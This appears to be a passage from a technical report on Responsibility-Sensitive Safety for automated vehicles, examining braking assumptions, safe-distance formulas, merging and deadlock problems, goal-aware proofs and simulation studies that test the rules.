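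On a level road, then, two cars in good condition can differ this much in braking only if they are on different surfaces. If both are on the same ice and brake at 2 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of about 26 m, so the 43 m gap is more than enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a case in snowy weather where the leader brakes with its tyres on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. A forecast or an average for that kilometre of road would not show the difference.

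Other causes are weaker but can add up:

- **Slope.** Gravity works against the brakes on the way down, and the car also presses less firmly on the road. On a 10% descent, a coefficient of 0.3 leaves only about 2 m/s².
- **Bends.** Tyres share their grip between turning and braking. A car that takes a bend of 50 m radius at 15 m/s on a wet road (μ = 0.6) has roughly 3.8 m/s² left for braking. The lane coordinates of RSS, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) points out, abstract from road geometry, so an engineer has to allow for the bend when choosing b_min.
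- **Tyres and brakes.** A badly worn tyre gets about 80% of the friction of a new one, according to *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023). That alone would reduce 8 m/s² to 6.4. Overheated brakes, or brakes wet from a puddle, reduce it further.

With b_min at 4 m/s², the sample values probably allow for most of these on a dry road, but not for standing water. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating video of hazardous driving conditions, uses a friction coefficient of 0.34 for a flooded road, which limits braking to about 3.3 m/s².

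The leader can also stop faster than expected. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on the road. Some tyre materials have a friction coefficient above 1, and some owners fit better tyres and brakes. A leader might also hit a boulder that has just fallen onto the road and stop dead. A follower 43 m behind that brakes at 4 m/s² would then hit the leader at about 14 m/s, even though it followed the basic proper response throughout. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the follower about 4 m short, and the RSS rule on evasive manoeuvres would require the harder braking if the car is capable of it.

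Hasuo's proof for a single lane explicitly includes an exclusion of this kind, called "no comet". If a comet causes the collision, the following car is not responsible. This settles the question of blame, but a controller's designer also wants to know how often unexpected obstacles, such as boulders and spilled cargo, appear.

### Errors in measurement

A car has to measure even the conditions that stay constant. Koopman and colleagues distinguish random sensor noise from errors in the car's model of its surroundings. Averaging many readings reduces noise, but a run of bad readings is always possible. Limiting such failures to one in a billion hours could take more readings than the car has time to collect before it must brake.

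The direction of an error also matters. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that estimates the friction under the vehicle ahead. Underestimating it is dangerous. If the car estimates that the vehicle ahead can brake at only 4 m/s² when it can brake at 8, the formula gives a safe distance of 18 m instead of 43. For the friction under the car's own tyres, the danger is in overestimating. A single estimate for the whole road therefore cannot guard against both errors, and the car would have to assume ice under itself and dry asphalt under the vehicle ahead.

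### A collision midway through braking

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula itself misses some collisions, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the follower has much better brakes than the leader, its calculated stopping point may be well behind the leader's even though the cars would have collided before reaching those points.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, but now the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader, perhaps a loaded lorry, at 4 m/s². The original formula gives about −11 m, which means that any gap counts as safe. But during the half-second response time, the follower may still be accelerating while the leader slows. If so, the follower gains 0.9 m on the leader and is 3.5 m/s faster when it starts to brake. It gains another 1.5 m before it slows to the leader's speed. If the initial gap is less than 2.4 m, the follower hits the leader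 while both are still moving.

The extended condition adds up these two losses. In the notation used so far, with b_min for the follower's braking and b_max for the leader's, the speed difference at the end of the response time is

w = (v_r − v_f) + (a + b_max)·ρ

and the gap must be at least

(v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a + b_max)·ρ² + w²/(2·(b_min − b_max))

or d_min, whichever is larger. The first two terms are the ground lost during the response time, and the last is the ground lost between then and the moment when the speeds match. The extra condition applies only if the follower is faster at the end of the response time (w > 0) and brakes harder than the leader (b_min > b_max). Otherwise the original formula stands. If the follower in the example arrives at 25 m/s instead of 20, the original formula asks for about 7 m and the extended one for about 12 m.

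The extra expression should also be used only when the leader is still moving as the speeds match. If the leader has already stopped, the expression treats it as if it were reversing and gives too large a distance. The original formula is correct in that case, so using the extra expression makes the car too cautious rather than unsafe.

The omission does not undermine the original proof, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b_min is smaller than b_max. The problem never arises for a car that uses one cautious pair of values for all traffic. It arises once a designer tries to shorten the gap by using the actual capabilities of the vehicle ahead, as Koopman and colleagues go on to propose.

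### Small domains with their own parameters

An autonomous vehicle's operational design domain is the range of roads, weather and traffic for which its developer designed it. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing this range into many "micro" domains, each with strict limits on slope, friction, braking and so on. One might cover dry, flat motorways and another icy hills. For each domain, the engineer proves that the car's following distance is safe in the worst case the limits allow. The car's software switches between domains as conditions change.

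They illustrate this with two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of up to 0.3 g. Some of their distances, in metres, are:

| Leader's braking | Follower at 0.05–0.1 g | Follower at 0.3–0.4 g | Follower at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 g | 621 | 26 | 2.2 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 | 100 | 41 |
| over 1 g | 727 | 132 | 72 |

The bottom row puts no upper limit on the leader's braking, so its distances assume that the leader stops instantly. The 2.2 m in the top right-hand corner comes from the extended condition, where the original formula would give zero. With one set of parameters for every road, the car would have to keep 727 m behind the vehicle ahead on a dry summer afternoon, when separate domains would often let it keep 41 m.

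Building this table takes engineering work. The full version has 42 cells for a single pair of speeds, and a practical system would also have to divide up the speeds and other factors. Koopman and colleagues want each domain tied to a physical test of its worst case. To save effort, they would treat rare conditions crudely, so that a car on an icy hill would drive very cautiously whatever the exact gradient. A domain is also useful only if the car can detect when it is in that domain, which may require testing its brakes from time to time.

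The greater drawback is that each guarantee in the proof now holds only if the car has selected the right domain, and that selection is probabilistic. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and want to keep probability out of the safety equations, confining it to the switching between domains, where prior expectations can guide the choice. For example, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather should switch to a domain that allows for ice before it detects any. They leave the mathematics of the switching for later work.

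Switching also creates a problem for the safety proof. If a car following at 41 m on a dry road finds that it may be on ice, while the leader still has good grip, the required distance jumps to 695 m. RSS proves safety by showing that every dangerous episode begins from a gap that was safe a moment earlier, but here the gap was safe only under the parameters of the domain the car has just left. The proofs for the two domains therefore don't cover the transition unless the car widens the gap before it reaches the ice. Early switching, as at the bridge, helps when the car can anticipate the hazard from a map or thermometer, but not when the hazard is a cargo spill.

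### A child behind a parked car

The car has to make assumptions about pedestrians it has not seen. Suppose it is travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h) beside a row of parked cars when a child steps out 10 m ahead. It covers 5.5 m before it reacts. Braking at 6 m/s² over the remaining 4.5 m, it is still doing about 8 m/s (29 km/h) when it reaches the child. If it had been travelling at 6 m/s, it would have stopped in 6 m.

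This car can stop within 10 m if it is travelling at about 8.4 m/s or less. If the child might step out 5 m ahead, the limit is 5.3 m/s, and at 2 m it is 2.7 m/s, about the pace of a jogger. Since a child could appear between any two parked cars, somebody has to choose the distance used to set the car's maximum speed.

The RSS rule on limited visibility does not determine that decision. It lets the car assume that hidden road users keep within set speeds, which may depend on the place, who has priority and the layout of the road. For a child hidden behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the car can assume the child will not run out. Under that assumption, the car may pass at 11 m/s. If the child does run out, the car will hit the child even if it brakes as required, and it will still have complied with the rule.

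Elsewhere, the paper calls for more care on a typical residential street, where pedestrians have priority and cars must yield and be cautious. For a visible pedestrian who is standing still, it suggests a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of 50 cm around the person. The 50 cm figure assumes that a pedestrian who starts to move will stop again, which a child chasing a ball may not do.

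A stricter designer might require the car to be at rest by the time a child reaches its path, wherever the child comes out. If that path lies 2 m from the parked cars, how fast the car may drive depends on how fast the child moves. An overview by IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional association, lists pedestrian speeds that researchers have found, the highest being 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. At 1.5 m/s, an average for people on a crossing without signals, the child takes 1.3 s to reach the car's path and the car may drive at 5 m/s. At 2.5 m/s, the average peak for joggers in a laboratory, the limit falls to 1.8 m/s. At 4.6 m/s, a maximum for jaywalkers, no speed is low enough, because the child is in front of the car before it has begun to brake.

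Koopman and colleagues say that if cars had to assume every parked car hid a child about to jump out, there would be constant gridlock. They would make the assumption depend on context. The risk is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and a ball rolling into the street should make the car slow to a very low speed. They also suggest that a first version of a vehicle might stay below 20 km/h in many settings. At that speed, the car in this example stops in a little over 5 m. Adjusting to context is closer to how a careful person drives, but it uses probabilities to decide what is safe, which the rule was supposed to do.

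### What IEEE 2846 standardises

The industry standard for such assumptions is IEEE 2846, published in 2022. It describes common driving situations and lists the quantities that a safety model must put a limit on for each kind of road user. For a car following another vehicle, the only entry is the hardest braking to expect from the vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the entries include speed and how sharply the person may turn. The standard requires the developer to assume a maximum but does not set its value.

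The limits should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

The standard has an amendment, 2846a, but no new edition. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the amendment covers additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, with the formal reissue due that summer. In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published a companion document, IEEE 3321, which explains how to find and validate values for the assumptions. The scope statements of both documents leave the choice of numbers to the developer.

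Data can inform the choice, within limits. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen to set values for the situations in IEEE 2846. For each quantity, they used the highest value that occurred. In 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car, no pedestrian moved sideways faster than 0.22 m/s. At that speed, a child would need nine seconds to cover the 2 m to the car's path, so the car could pass at any speed that a town allows.

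The low figure partly reflects how Certad and colleagues sorted the cases. They counted a pedestrian as "beside" the car only if the two paths would never cross, and put people who stepped into the road in another category. A car on the street has to act before it is clear which category a pedestrian belongs to. Three hours on one campus is also a short time to observe something as rare as a child running out.

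### Who should choose the numbers

All these assumptions involve the same trade-off as b_max. Cautious values slow traffic down, in the extreme to a standstill, while with milder values the proof covers fewer situations. Koopman and colleagues object to calling a value the "worst case" when it is only very likely to hold, which they say "simply buries the problem".

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would leave the choice of parameter values to regulators because the parameters define what one driver may assume about another. They would allow different values for wet, icy or snowy roads, and for robots and humans, since a robot reacts faster and can brake more effectively. *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (Elli and Weast, 2021) also presents RSS as resting on reasonable assumptions that balance safety against usefulness, a trade-off human drivers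 make implicitly. By 2022 there was a small precedent in a German rule, cited in the IEEE overview, that lets an automated lane-keeping system assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value for b_max, the 43 m gap becomes 48 m.

This is a good answer for b_max and for the behaviour of pedestrians, where the question is what people may fairly expect of one another. A regulator can declare that nobody need allow for a leading car that brakes harder than 10 m/s², and that settles who is to blame if one does. The answer is weaker for b_min, because a declaration can't give a car on ice more grip. The regulator can require the car to detect the ice or stay off the road, but the car can comply only if it can estimate its own braking ability well enough.

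Choosing the numbers responsibly also requires measuring how often road users exceed them. If the proof fails whenever the car ahead brakes too hard or a child runs too fast, those events must be rare enough to meet Mobileye's target of one fatal accident in a billion hours, allowing for the many that kill no one. Measuring their frequency is easier than testing a whole vehicle, because the data can come from ordinary traffic and remain valid when the planning software changes. But the safety claim still depends on the result of that statistical work.

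## Rules that a stationary vehicle satisfies

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the first four RSS rules, because it will not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly, take anyone's right of way or hit a child it could not see. A parked car satisfies any rule set made only of prohibitions, unless one of them forbids standing still. Such a rule set is easy to obey, which is half of what sufficiency requires, but it fails the other half because a car can comply without ever driving.

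No company would sell a car that never moves. The practical difficulty arises during a trip, when the rules require a moving car to stop and then either prevent it from setting off again or do not require it to.

### Stopping in a live lane

Hasuo notes that a proper response typically runs until the vehicle has stopped, and it can be harsh by other standards, such as comfort. The safety proof takes no account of where the vehicle stops. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the inside lane of a motorway when the vehicle ahead breaks down. Braking at 4 m/s², the car stops behind it after a little over six seconds. The car still complies with RSS, although it is now stationary in a live lane, as robotaxis have sometimes been on city streets. Under RSS, the driver approaching from behind is responsible for avoiding a collision with it.

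The fifth rule, on evasive manoeuvres, is an exception because it can require a stationary car to move out of the way, but RSS counts a manoeuvre as evasive only if it avoids the collision. With the parameter values of the 43 m example (ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s², b_max = 8 m/s²), a driver approaching a stopped car at 25 m/s needs a safe distance of about 101 m. If the driver has still not braked half a second after the distance becomes unsafe, 88 m remain. Even if the stopped car had a clear road ahead and pulled away at 3 m/s², the other car would hit it about five seconds later at a relative speed of 10 m/s. The rule therefore does not require the stopped car to pull away. It could only escape sideways, perhaps into a lane where the traffic is also moving at 25 m/s.

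### The gap a merging car needs

Joining moving traffic is difficult even for a car that has not stopped. Take a car on a slip road that has matched the motorway traffic at 25 m/s. It must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the rule against reckless cut-ins also makes it answer for the distance it leaves to the vehicle behind. With the same values and equal speeds, the safe-distance formula reduces to

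d = v²/16 + 0.875·v + 0.66

which gives about 62 m at 25 m/s. A car 5 m long therefore needs a gap of 62 + 5 + 62, or, before rounding, about 128 m.

If the vehicles on the motorway are 50 m apart, each driver is keeping the two-second gap that many driving instructors recommend, and the lane carries about 1,640 vehicles an hour. The car will never find the 128 m gap it needs in this traffic. It would not find one even if every driver complied with RSS and kept exactly 62 m from the vehicle ahead.

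Real traffic is less evenly spaced. In a crude model where vehicles arrive at random with the same average flow, about one gap in eleven is long enough. But a car moving at the speed of the traffic stays beside the same gap, so it must speed up or slow down to reach another before the slip road ends.

The result depends on the parameter values. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) cites an average reaction time of 0.83 s for automated vehicles in Californian trials, longer than the 0.5 s assumed so far. The table shows the effect of this and other changes at 25 m/s.

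| Assumptions | Safe distance (m) | Gap for a 5 m car (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the 43 m example | 62 | 128 |
| Same, with a response time of 0.83 s | 77 | 159 |
| Sample values quoted by Hasuo | 50 | 106 |
| Same as the first row, with followers braking at 8 m/s² | 18 | 40 |

Only the values in the last row let the car merge into a 50 m gap. If the designer changes only b_min, the car can merge once b_min reaches about 7.2 m/s² for both it and the vehicle behind, which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road. With the original values, a 50 m gap is enough if speeds drop to about 13 m/s (47 km/h), but drivers usually leave smaller gaps when they slow down.

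A developer can fit better brakes and faster computers to the merging car, but not to the car behind it. Suppose the merging car can brake at 8 m/s² and so needs only 18 m in front. If the driver behind takes a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², the merging car needs about 85 m behind it, and the total is still 108 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require driving to be useful, and they reject the reading of "careful" that forbids a car from ever making anyone else adjust. Under RSS, a car stopped at the end of the slip road may pull out if the nearest approaching driver, at 25 m/s, is about 101 m away, because that driver can still brake in time. If the driver must never need to brake, even gently, and the car accelerates at 3 m/s², that distance must be about 176 m, which is 75 m more. In a steady stream with 50 m gaps, though, the car has to wait under either reading, and it holds up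 everyone behind it on the slip road. With these values and this traffic, RSS does not meet the usefulness requirement. Milder values would fix that but weaken the guarantees.

### When other drivers make room

Human drivers can merge into such traffic, partly because others let them in. Suppose the driver behind the 50 m gap slows to 20 m/s, the merging car does the same, and the vehicle ahead continues at 25 m/s. The merging car then needs only 29 m in front, because the vehicle ahead is pulling away, and 43 m behind. The whole gap must be 77 m long. It grows by 5 m every second, so it is long enough about five and a half seconds after both have slowed.

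RSS allows the driver behind, who has priority, to do this but does not require it. A planner that relies only on what others must do therefore cannot count on the extra 27 m.

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the general problem for robots moving through crowds in *Unfreezing the Robot*. A planner predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids all of them. Once the crowd is dense enough, every way forward appears unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of individuals would not solve the problem, because in a dense crowd there may be no free path until people move aside. The usual explanation had been that the predictions were too uncertain, so that each person seemed to fill too much of the space. Pedestrians get through by making room for each other, so Trautman and Krause's planner modelled the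 robot and the pedestrians jointly. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, it did about as well as the pedestrians or better.

The merging car has the same problem, although RSS does assume some cooperation from the driver behind, who is expected to brake when the gap becomes dangerous. RSS does not assume that anyone will open a gap beforehand. Predicting that someone will would get the car moving, but a driver who usually makes room might not do so this time, and the safety proof would then depend on the prediction being right. One way to keep the proof is to use the prediction only for the approach. The car drives as if the gap will open, but moves across only once it has opened.

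Lin and colleagues built a planner that extends RSS to motorway merges. It distinguishes merging ahead of a vehicle from merging behind it, and cooperative vehicles from uncooperative ones. To merge ahead of an uncooperative vehicle, for example, the car must still be a safe distance in front even if that vehicle accelerates during the first half of the lane change. Cooperative vehicles can negotiate by radio and brake or accelerate to make a gap. In simulation, the planner shortened the merging length by 53.0% and the merging time by 73.5%.

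These are substantial improvements, but they are little evidence about a car that cannot merge at all, since it has no merging time to measure. Lin and colleagues also assume that no radio messages are lost. If the car keeps finding too little space, their rule requires it to stop before the side lane ends and try again from there. On a road where the other vehicles cannot negotiate, the extended rules still allow the car to wait at the end of the slip road.

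### Deadlock between compliant vehicles

Standstills would still occur if every car were automated and compliant. In the familiar case, four cars wait for one another at a crossroads because there is no rule about who goes first. RSS does have a rule for stopped cars that are too close together in a car park, where there are no lanes to define priority. Each may drive away from the other. If two cars have met nose to nose in a narrow aisle, each may reverse but neither may advance. Neither has to reverse, so both can comply by staying where they are. If each also has a stationary car close behind it, neither may move at all until somebody further back makes room.

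Cars can also block each other while they are moving. Suppose two cars travel side by side at the same speed on a motorway, where one needs to move left for an exit and the other needs to move right to continue. The safety rules forbid either car from drifting towards the other. If both run the same software and both slow down to drop in behind, they remain level. They cannot collide, but both may miss their turning. A programmer can prevent this with a priority rule, a message between the cars or a random delay, but the safety rules do not require any of these.

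The "utopia" result is consistent with all of this, because it promises only that compliant cars will not collide.

### Proving that a car reaches the shoulder

Hasuo and several co-authors extended RSS to goal-aware RSS, which aims to guarantee arrival as well as safety. The proof for an ordinary RSS rule shows only that the proper response avoids a collision, while the proof for a goal-aware rule must also show that the car has reached a stated goal by the end of the response.

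Their main example is an emergency stop on the hard shoulder. The car is in Lane 1 of a one-way road and must stop at a set place on the shoulder, Lane 3. Two other vehicles are in Lane 2, and a third is in Lane 1. In an account of the method, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, point out that a car concerned only with the distance to the vehicle ahead can be trapped in Lane 1. The goal-aware rule divides the journey into four stages:

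1. The car adjusts its speed until it can merge safely, either between the two vehicles in Lane 2 or behind both.
2. It changes to Lane 2.
3. It changes to the shoulder.
4. It continues at a steady speed and then brakes, so that it stops at the set place.

Each stage has its own proper response and a precondition that must hold when the stage begins. The engineer works out the preconditions backwards from the last stage, because each stage has to end in a state from which the next can succeed. When the last stage begins, the car must be on the shoulder and at least v²/(2·b_min) metres from the stopping place. For a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², that distance is 50 m. If the stopping place is 150 m ahead, the car cruises for five seconds and then brakes for five.

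Suppose the car is in Lane 1, level with the rear vehicle in Lane 2, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The car plans to slow to 15 m/s and merge behind that vehicle. Stopping from 15 m/s takes 28 m. If each lane change takes four seconds, the car covers 60 m during each, so it must begin to leave Lane 2 at least 88 m before the stopping place and Lane 1 at least 148 m before it. Slowing down and dropping back to a safe distance takes another 78 m, so the car must start slowing at least 226 m before the stopping place. The published rule allows a shorter distance because it lets the car brake while moving onto the shoulder. Plain RSS has no such deadline, because it counts driving side by side as safe, and the car may therefore stay in Lane 1 until it has passed the stopping place.

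Merging between the two vehicles can instead require the car to accelerate to leave enough space behind it, but accelerating to 25 m/s increases its stopping distance from 50 m to 78 m. The car might also come too close to the third vehicle, which is in Lane 1. The precondition for the first stage has to account for the space behind the car, its stopping distance and its distance from the third vehicle together.

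The proof uses a program logic, a system for deriving what must be true after a program has run from what was true before. Its basic statement has the form

{A} α {B} : S

and means that if the program α starts while A is true, it finishes, B is true when it finishes, and S is true throughout. For a driving rule, α is the proper response, A its precondition, B the goal, and S includes the safe distances. The stages can be joined because, as *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, a program that leads from A to B and another that leads from B to C together lead from A to C.

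The words "it finishes" require the car to make progress. To prove that a stretch of driving ends, the engineer finds a quantity that falls to zero, such as the remaining distance. The logic requires proof that this quantity falls at no less than some fixed rate, because a quantity can keep falling without ever reaching zero. For example, a car that starts at 20 m/s and steadily halves its speed every second keeps getting closer to a point 40 m ahead, but it never covers more than about 29 m.

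The developers also tested the rule in simulation. A trajectory planner did the ordinary driving, first on its own, then supervised by plain RSS, then supervised by the goal-aware rule. The car reached the shoulder safely with the goal-aware rule but not with plain RSS. Plain RSS was never designed to take a car to the shoulder, but the test used it as Mobileye intended, as a filter, with a separate planner responsible for progress. In this test, that combination was not enough to reach the goal.

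### What the pull-over proof assumes

The other vehicles in the scenario keep a constant speed and stay in their lanes. If one of them brakes or accelerates, the car may fail to reach the shoulder, but the developers say it will still avoid a collision. The shoulder in the scenario is also empty, so the guarantee does not cover a shoulder where another vehicle has already broken down.

The guarantee applies only once the precondition holds. A car that develops a fault 100 m before the last stopping place, with traffic alongside, may be unable to meet the precondition. If so, it needs another plan, which may well be to stop in its lane.

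The original proof also leaves out the decision module, which switches between the planner and the safe response. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled it in Event-B, a language in which engineers develop a design in steps and prove each step consistent with the last. They found that in the final stage the module must switch if the car might violate the precondition after accelerating as hard as possible for two more control cycles. At 20 m/s, this raises the distance from 50 m to about 57 m with cycles of a tenth of a second, and to about 131 m with one-second cycles.

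Kobayashi and colleagues use a safe-distance formula without a response time, which gives 25 m instead of 43 m for two cars at 20 m/s. They handle switching delays separately in the Event-B model, so the 25 m excludes any distance needed for those delays.

Every new scenario needs its own derivation. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* applies the approach to intersections, while *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) warns that deriving the many necessary rules by hand would be hard to scale and maintain. A full specification would need a goal-aware rule for every situation in which a car might otherwise wait too long.

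### Is a progress requirement enough?

A rule that the car must eventually merge or arrive needs a deadline, because otherwise the car can wait any length of time without breaking it. But a deadline can conflict with the safe distances. If the car must merge within 30 seconds and every gap in the traffic is 50 m or less, too short for the safe distances, it cannot obey both rules. The designer must then decide which rule takes priority, as discussed later.

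Goal-aware RSS avoids the conflict by guaranteeing progress only from states in which the car can achieve it. This works well for decisions the car can make early, such as when to start pulling over. It helps less on a slip road, where the car is already committed to merging and the gap it needs may not appear.

A deeper difficulty is that progress depends more on other drivers than safety does. The safe distance protects the car whatever the leader does, provided the leader brakes no harder than b_max. But a driver in the next lane can prevent a merge by staying alongside, without braking hard or breaking any RSS rule. A proof of progress must rule out this behaviour, so it needs stronger assumptions than a proof of safety. This is why the pull-over proof assumes constant speeds to show that the car arrives, but not to show that it avoids a collision.

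An unconditional duty to make progress is therefore too much to impose on one car in open traffic. Drivers who can make room would have to share the duty. Such a rule need not change how RSS calculates limits for each pair of cars, because a duty to slow down for a merging car is one more limit on acceleration, and the car could still obey the strictest limit. The rule would also need to cap how many cars each driver must let in. Otherwise, a steady queue on the slip road could bring the motorway to a halt even though every driver on it was following the rules.

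## What simulations, traffic recordings and crash counts show

The failures described so far were mostly found by calculation, which can show that a car following the rules might do harm but not how often it would. Researchers have looked for evidence in simulated traffic, recordings of human drivers and reports of crashes involving driverless cars. In a simulation, a car can follow the rules and the outcome can still be bad. Researchers can use recordings to measure how far ordinary driving departs from the rules. Crash reports show how often harm occurs, but they do not include which rules the car was following.

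### Searching for failures in simulation

A program can check a run against RSS only if the rules are in a language it can evaluate. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) translates the rules on following distance and sideways distance into signal temporal logic (STL). The formula for following requires the proper response from the moment a safe distance becomes unsafe. If the margin is negative, meaning the run violated the formula, the program also reports which part failed.

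A year later, *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) applied a version of this monitor to a simulated car. The car drove for ten seconds on a straight three-lane motorway with two other vehicles that manoeuvred at random. It followed a set path at up to 25 m/s, relied on simulated camera, lidar and radar, and could brake or steer to avoid the other vehicles. A simpler rule, used for comparison, forbade the car to come within a fixed distance of them.

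| How the runs were chosen | Runs | Came too close | Too close but RSS-compliant | Broke RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 594 | 384 | 229 |
| By a search for close approaches | 1,000 | 980 | 406 | 594 |
| By a search for RSS violations | 350 | 300 | 243 | 58 |

In about 65% of the random runs in which the car came too close, it was complying with RSS. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wanted to find faults in the controller, so they regarded these 384 compliant runs as meaningless and would discard them. The runs are still useful for judging whether RSS is sufficient.

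However, they are weaker evidence than their number makes them seem, because a close approach is not necessarily a collision and in some runs the vehicles started very close together. The parameter values are also odd. The paper lists 2.5 m/s² as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead and 4 m/s² as the minimum for the car behind. With both cars at 20 m/s, the safe-distance formula then gives a negative number, so the follower could drive almost bumper to bumper and still comply. When the follower can brake harder than the car ahead, as here, the original formula can miss a collision midway through braking. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say they chose their values for demonstration and that these may be unrealistic. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often a car following a sensible version of RSS would get into a dangerous situation.

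More than two-thirds of the 229 violations in the random runs involved sideways movement, while only 36 came from braking too gently. In one run, the car braked as soon as it detected the vehicle ahead, but it had already broken the rules by accelerating too hard.

The search for RSS violations found one in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 22.9% for random sampling. A controller may therefore pass such a search only because the search is poor at finding violations.

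Later work uses RSS to guide the search for dangerous situations. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) includes the RSS distance in the reward for its learning algorithm. *ScenePilot*, from May 2026, also calculates a shorter distance based on braking alone, without the response time and cautious braking values of RSS. A tester can use this shorter distance to distinguish a situation that only breaks RSS from one in which no braking could have prevented a crash.

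*Slow Down, Move Over* explains that a proof already covers every controller within the model's limits, and the remaining task is to detect when the real situation falls outside those limits. Simulation is useful for exploring what happens in such situations.

### Assigning fault in a simulated crash

An automatic search for crashes tends to find ones that the car could do little to prevent, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used RSS to filter these out. Their simulated car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from whatever is ahead, as it approached a pedestrian crossing. A learning algorithm controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and received the highest reward for collisions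 that required the most likely behaviour.

One version of the algorithm was trained on collisions alone, and another on collisions in which the car had also responded improperly under RSS. The comparison used only the sequences, out of 1,000 drawn, that ended in a collision. In the collisions that the first version found, the car was most often not at fault. Every collision that the second version found involved some improper behaviour by the car, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it, which is a more useful failure for an engineer to study than a pedestrian walking into the car's side.

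Corso and colleagues also give an example of a collision in which the RSS check classifies the car's behaviour as proper at every step. The car brakes strongly, and the pedestrian hits its front corner.

How much blame the car would get here under RSS depends on which of the RSS rules the tester includes. Corso and colleagues used only the rules for keeping a distance lengthwise and sideways, and left out right of way, so "proper" in their experiment means only that the car obeyed those distance rules. When a pedestrian approaches from the side, the rules can require only that the car not drift sideways, so a car driving straight may keep going. But the scene is a pedestrian crossing, where traffic law commonly gives the pedestrian priority, and the car might well have been at fault under rules that included that priority.

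These experiments, from 2019 and 2020, show that a search can find collisions in which none of the tested rules is broken, and that the result depends heavily on which rules and parameters are chosen. They provide little evidence of how well current driving software performs.

### Human driving measured against RSS

Hekmatnejad and colleagues first tried their monitor on real traffic. They took 29 motorway scenes from CommonRoad, a public library of traffic situations, with an average of 48 cars per scene and about seven seconds of recording per car. In the following-distance formula, they used a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 5.5 m/s², and braking of 4 and 10 m/s². About 5.9% of the checks showed a violation. When they added a rule for vehicles that were too close in both directions, the share rose to 12.3%. They concluded that human drivers do not break RSS often if one assumes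 fast reactions.

That conclusion depends on what the 5.9% measures, which is the share of checks that found a violation. Each check compared one car with one of its neighbours, and a car had nearly nine neighbours on average, so roughly 1,390 cars produced about 12,250 checks. The 722 violations come to about one for every two cars, or slightly more than one per car with the added rule. Some cars may account for several violations, and in some checks the neighbour may have been at fault. Even so, violations seem to have been fairly common within seven seconds of driving.

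Most of the 722 violations again concerned sideways movement, mainly acceleration above 3 m/s². Some may be measurement errors. The recordings give a position every tenth of a second, and if a program calculates acceleration from successive positions, an error of 3 cm in one of them can add 3 m/s² to the result.

The monitor's result can depend on very brief changes in the gap between cars. In one recording, a car changed lanes about 20 m ahead of another. By the monitor's values, the gap was unsafe for almost the whole recording, apart from two intervals of about a tenth of a second in which it just became safe. Each time it became unsafe again, the rear car was required to brake. It did not brake at 4 m/s² after the second interval, so the monitor reported a violation. If the gap had never become safe, the formula for following would not have applied.

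Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested how much the values matter by varying them in a single busy scene. The table gives the number of violations they counted, and the distances that the RSS formulas require for two cars travelling straight ahead at 25 m/s.

| Acceleration and braking values | Response time (s) | Distance lengthwise (m) | Distance sideways (m) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 20 |
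| Mild | 0.5 | 8 | 0.9 | 33 |
| Mild | 2 | 71 | 8.4 | 435 |
| Original | 0.3 | 65 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Original | 0.5 | 78 | 1.9 | 204 |
| Original | 2 | 192 | 24 | 606 |
| Strict | 0.3 | 176 | 2.0 | 261 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 205 | 4.9 | 583 |
| Strict | 2 | 476 | 72 | 902 |

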